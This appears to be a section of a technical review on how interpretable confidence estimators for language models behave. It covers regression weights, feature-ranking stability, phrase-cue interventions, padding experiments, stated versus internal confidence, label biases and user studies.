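The weights of a logistic regression are faithful, since they are the model, but they may not be a good explanation. Suppose one feature measures agreement between resampled answers and another measures agreement after a paraphrase, both on a scale where 0 is average. The two are usually almost equal. The table gives the confidence for four answers under three sets of weights, with no constant term.

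| Weights | A: features 1.0, 1.1 | B: features 0.2, 0.1 | C: features −1.0, −0.9 | D: features 1.0, −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 and −3 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

For A, B and C, the first two rules are practically the same estimator, but a reader would conclude from the first that both kinds of agreement matter equally and from the second that paraphrasing is useless. The third rule ranks them in the same order, although it seems to count agreement after a paraphrase as a sign of error. If the training data contain hardly any answers like D, we can't tell from them which rule is right. Such answers may be more common on a new task, where the choice of rule would matter a great deal.

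The penalty on large weights often decides between the rules. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 2, 4 and 34 for the three rules, so it favors splitting the weight evenly. Lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which is 2, 2 and 8. The first two rules therefore tie, and small chance variations in the training data usually lead lasso to keep one feature and drop the other. An unrelated third feature with a weight of 1.5 would rank first under ridge, ahead of two features with a weight of 1, but second under lasso, behind one feature with a weight of 2.

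This may partly explain why so few features had noticeable weights in some of Pedapati and colleagues' regressions. Their features overlap a lot, so a feature with a weight near zero can still be informative. But the same feature ranked first in all four regressions for SQuAD, which would be unlikely if the choice were arbitrary.

The ranking also depends on the features' units. The usual remedy is to standardize the features, which amounts to multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. In the invented rule, the weights are −0.8 for the number of meaning groups and 3 for overlap. If the standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.2, the standardized weights are −0.96 and 0.6, so meaning groups rank first. On an easier dataset, where the answers nearly always agree, the number of groups might have a standard deviation of only 0.4. Its standardized weight would then be −0.32, and overlap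 would rank first even though the rule is the same. If the fit penalizes large weights, standardizing has to happen before fitting. Otherwise the penalty falls hardest on features that need a large weight only because they vary over a small range.

A sum over similar features is much more stable than the individual weights. For answer A, the two kinds of agreement together add 2.1 to the log-odds under the first rule and 2.0 under the second. A user can trust that agreement raised this score by about 2, but not how that amount is split between resampling and paraphrasing.

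### How stable are feature rankings?

*Stability Evaluation of Confidence Features Across Model and Data Variants* (2026) offers only weak evidence that the most important confidence features depend on the model and the questions. It trained random forests on seven such features for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it fine-tuned on questions about procurement. On procurement questions, the most important feature for the original model was the variance of the similarity between answers; on trivia, it was the lowest token probability. For the fine-tuned version, it was the average similarity on both. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻²⁴ for the differences between these settings, but it calculated the importances several hundred times per setting, which can make p-values tiny without adding independent data. The study also covers only two closely related models and uses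 labels from a judge model, and two of the top features both measure how similar the answers are.

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, worked on a larger scale, with seven models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They defined confidence as the probability the model gives to its chosen option, and used lasso regression to predict it from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared in the reasoning. Some short phrases had similar associations with confidence across models. For example, "final answer" went with higher confidence and "mistake" with lower. Few longer phrases were shared by several models, and the weights of shared phrases differed substantially in size and sometimes in sign. When they fitted the regression to open-ended tasks, with P(True) as the confidence, the new weights correlated with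 the original ones at 0.54 to 0.73.

### A weight isn't a cause

For one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the phrases with large negative weights include "really stuck", which expresses doubt, but also "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", which reflect the topic of the question. The topic phrases presumably have negative weights because this model is less confident in its answers to questions about boats on rivers or right-angled triangles, so preventing it from writing "km upstream" wouldn't make the boat questions easier.

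Finding out which phrases have an effect requires varying their use, so Ozaki and colleagues told each model either to avoid or to use the five phrases with the largest positive weights. If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should lower ECE and using them should raise it.

| Model | ECE normally | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
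| R1 Qwen3 8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

When the models used the phrases, ECE fell in five of the seven, although Ozaki and colleagues write that using them made the models more overconfident, as expected. In two of these five, ECE fell almost exactly as much as when the models avoided the phrases. Avoiding the phrases gave a lower ECE than using them in six models, but the difference was less than 0.01 in three of the six. Much of the change probably comes simply from adding an instruction.

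ECE also depends on accuracy, which the instructions affected too. When Phi-4 mini had to use the phrases, its accuracy fell from 0.660 to 0.245. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.38, down from probably about 0.9. The phrases supposedly raise confidence, but confidence fell sharply when the model had to use them, most likely because the instruction disrupted its answers.

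A second version of the experiment uses no instructions and instead makes the phrases less probable while the model writes. This lowered ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. It is better evidence that wording affects confidence, although changing the wording also changes the reasoning that follows.

### Adding 20,000 tokens of counting

*U-Space* reports a cleaner intervention, which keeps the answer the same. The researchers took the answers of Google's Gemma 4 to 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is. They filled the space for reasoning with "1, 2, 3, …", up to 20,000 tokens, and checked each time that the model would still give the same answer. A good confidence score should not change, since neither the answer nor its correctness does.

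Scores that add up uncertainty over all tokens kept rising, while scores that average it, such as mean entropy, moved towards the value for counting, which is very predictable. As an invented example, suppose that 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, and someone adds 900 tokens of counting with an average of 0.01. The total rises from 50 to 59, which makes the answer look more doubtful, but the average falls from 0.5 to 0.059, which makes it look less doubtful. In a logistic regression with a weight of −4 on average entropy, that fall alone would raise the confidence from 0.50 to 0.85.

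Scores that depend on a single position changed less. The probability of the first token hardly changed, and a score taken from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning changed modestly and then levelled off.

But real reasoning isn't counting, so the experiment doesn't show that length explains why these scores usually work. To test whether it does, *U-Space* divides real answers into ten groups of similar length and calculates AUROC within each. The AUROC of length alone falls from 0.686 to 0.524. Average entropy falls only from 0.673 to 0.658, while TokUR, a score that adds up uncertainty over the tokens, falls from 0.696 to 0.602. So average entropy contains information beyond length, even though it is easy to manipulate with padding.

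### What the features really measure

A feature can also measure less than its name suggests. For example, a model's stated confidence may not reflect how certain it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer in 30 models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, and a correlation of that size explains only about 2% of the variance. One reason is that many models almost always report a confidence of 8 to 10 out of 10. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the probability. Telling models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

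Stated confidence may still be useful when it correlates weakly with the answer probability, because the answer probability isn't the true chance of being right either. But a positive regression weight on stated confidence isn't evidence that the model can inspect its own certainty.

Other features, such as the number of meaning groups and the demand ratings, have a plain meaning but come from an opaque model. If the network that forms the groups wrongly separates "Bonn" from "It was Bonn", the count goes from one to two, and the invented rule lowers the confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. A user can catch this error by reading the five answers, but can't check a coordinate of a hidden state that way. However, a new version of the network may change how the feature behaves while its weight stays the same.

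*U-Space* tries to make hidden states interpretable by finding directions in them that separate words of doubt from words of certainty. It does this for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Each token gets a value for each kind. A single score combines these directions with average entropy and needs no correctness labels. Among answers of similar length, it reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, which is 0.02 to 0.05 above the best other method for each model. Pushing the hidden states along the directions made models hesitate on easy questions, so the directions affect behaviour. The values for individual tokens are less convincing as explanations. In an answer about Hamlet, the word "play" registers mainly as ambiguity and "her" as general uncertainty, and it is hard to see what a user should conclude from either.

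### When features and labels share a length bias

Testing an estimator can't replace reading it when the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. Suppose a model writes 200 short answers and 200 long ones, and gets 140 of each right. Labels based on text overlap wrongly mark half of the correct long answers as incorrect. The labels then show 70% of the short answers as right but only 35% of the long ones.

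In a logistic regression with length as its only feature, being long multiplies the predicted odds of a correct answer by 0.23. On new answers with the same kind of labels, the model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.68. With accurate labels, its AUROC would be 0.50, because length is unrelated to correctness here. No test on held-out data would reveal the problem, but a person who saw such a large weight on length might wonder why and regrade some of the long answers.

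A negative weight on length doesn't by itself show that an estimator is biased against long answers, because wrong answers do come with longer reasoning in many models. The bias is also harder to see when length isn't a named feature. Long answers have low probabilities, so a regression can learn the same bias through a positive weight on answer probability, which looks reasonable.

An opaque grader can learn this shortcut too, but it has no readable weight that would make researchers suspect it. They can still test for the shortcut by changing the length of answers or comparing answers of similar length, as Hayes and colleagues did with hedging phrases in Pinocchio's input. But they have to think of the shortcut first, which is easier with a list of weights.

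### Do people make better decisions?

Some writers on medical AI argue that a less accurate but readable system could lead to better treatment, because doctors might use its output more wisely. Nobody seems to have tested the equivalent claim for language models by giving people the same confidence scores with and without the readable rule that produced them.

The closest experiment, from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), concerns apartment prices. The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main design, participants saw a linear model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone got the same predictions, so only the presentation could cause differences between the groups' decisions.

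People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow its predictions more closely, although the model was more accurate than they were. The model priced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high, and people who saw the weights were less likely to correct it, probably because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights also did better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

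This result is evidence against the idea that showing weights helps people catch errors. But the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, whereas the developers in Rudin's work on the electrical grid spent weeks looking for faults in a model. Readability may be more useful to an estimator's developers than to the people who use its scores.

Studies with language models have not settled the question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. The systems gave a confidence and an explanation with each answer. The players trusted explanations that contained quotes or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. When the players and the AI systems disagreed, choosing an answer by the systems' stated confidence was hardly better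 than chance. Still, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people benefit from seeing a score's components. It used AI systems that answered questions about images and explained their answers. One score measured whether the explanation fitted the image, and another measured whether it distinguished the answer from the alternatives. On one dataset, people benefited most from seeing the product of the two scores. Compared with seeing the explanation alone, this raised their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced their reliance on wrong answers by 15.4%. Showing both scores side by side also helped, but less. The result may not apply to scores that judge answers, because these scores judged explanations.
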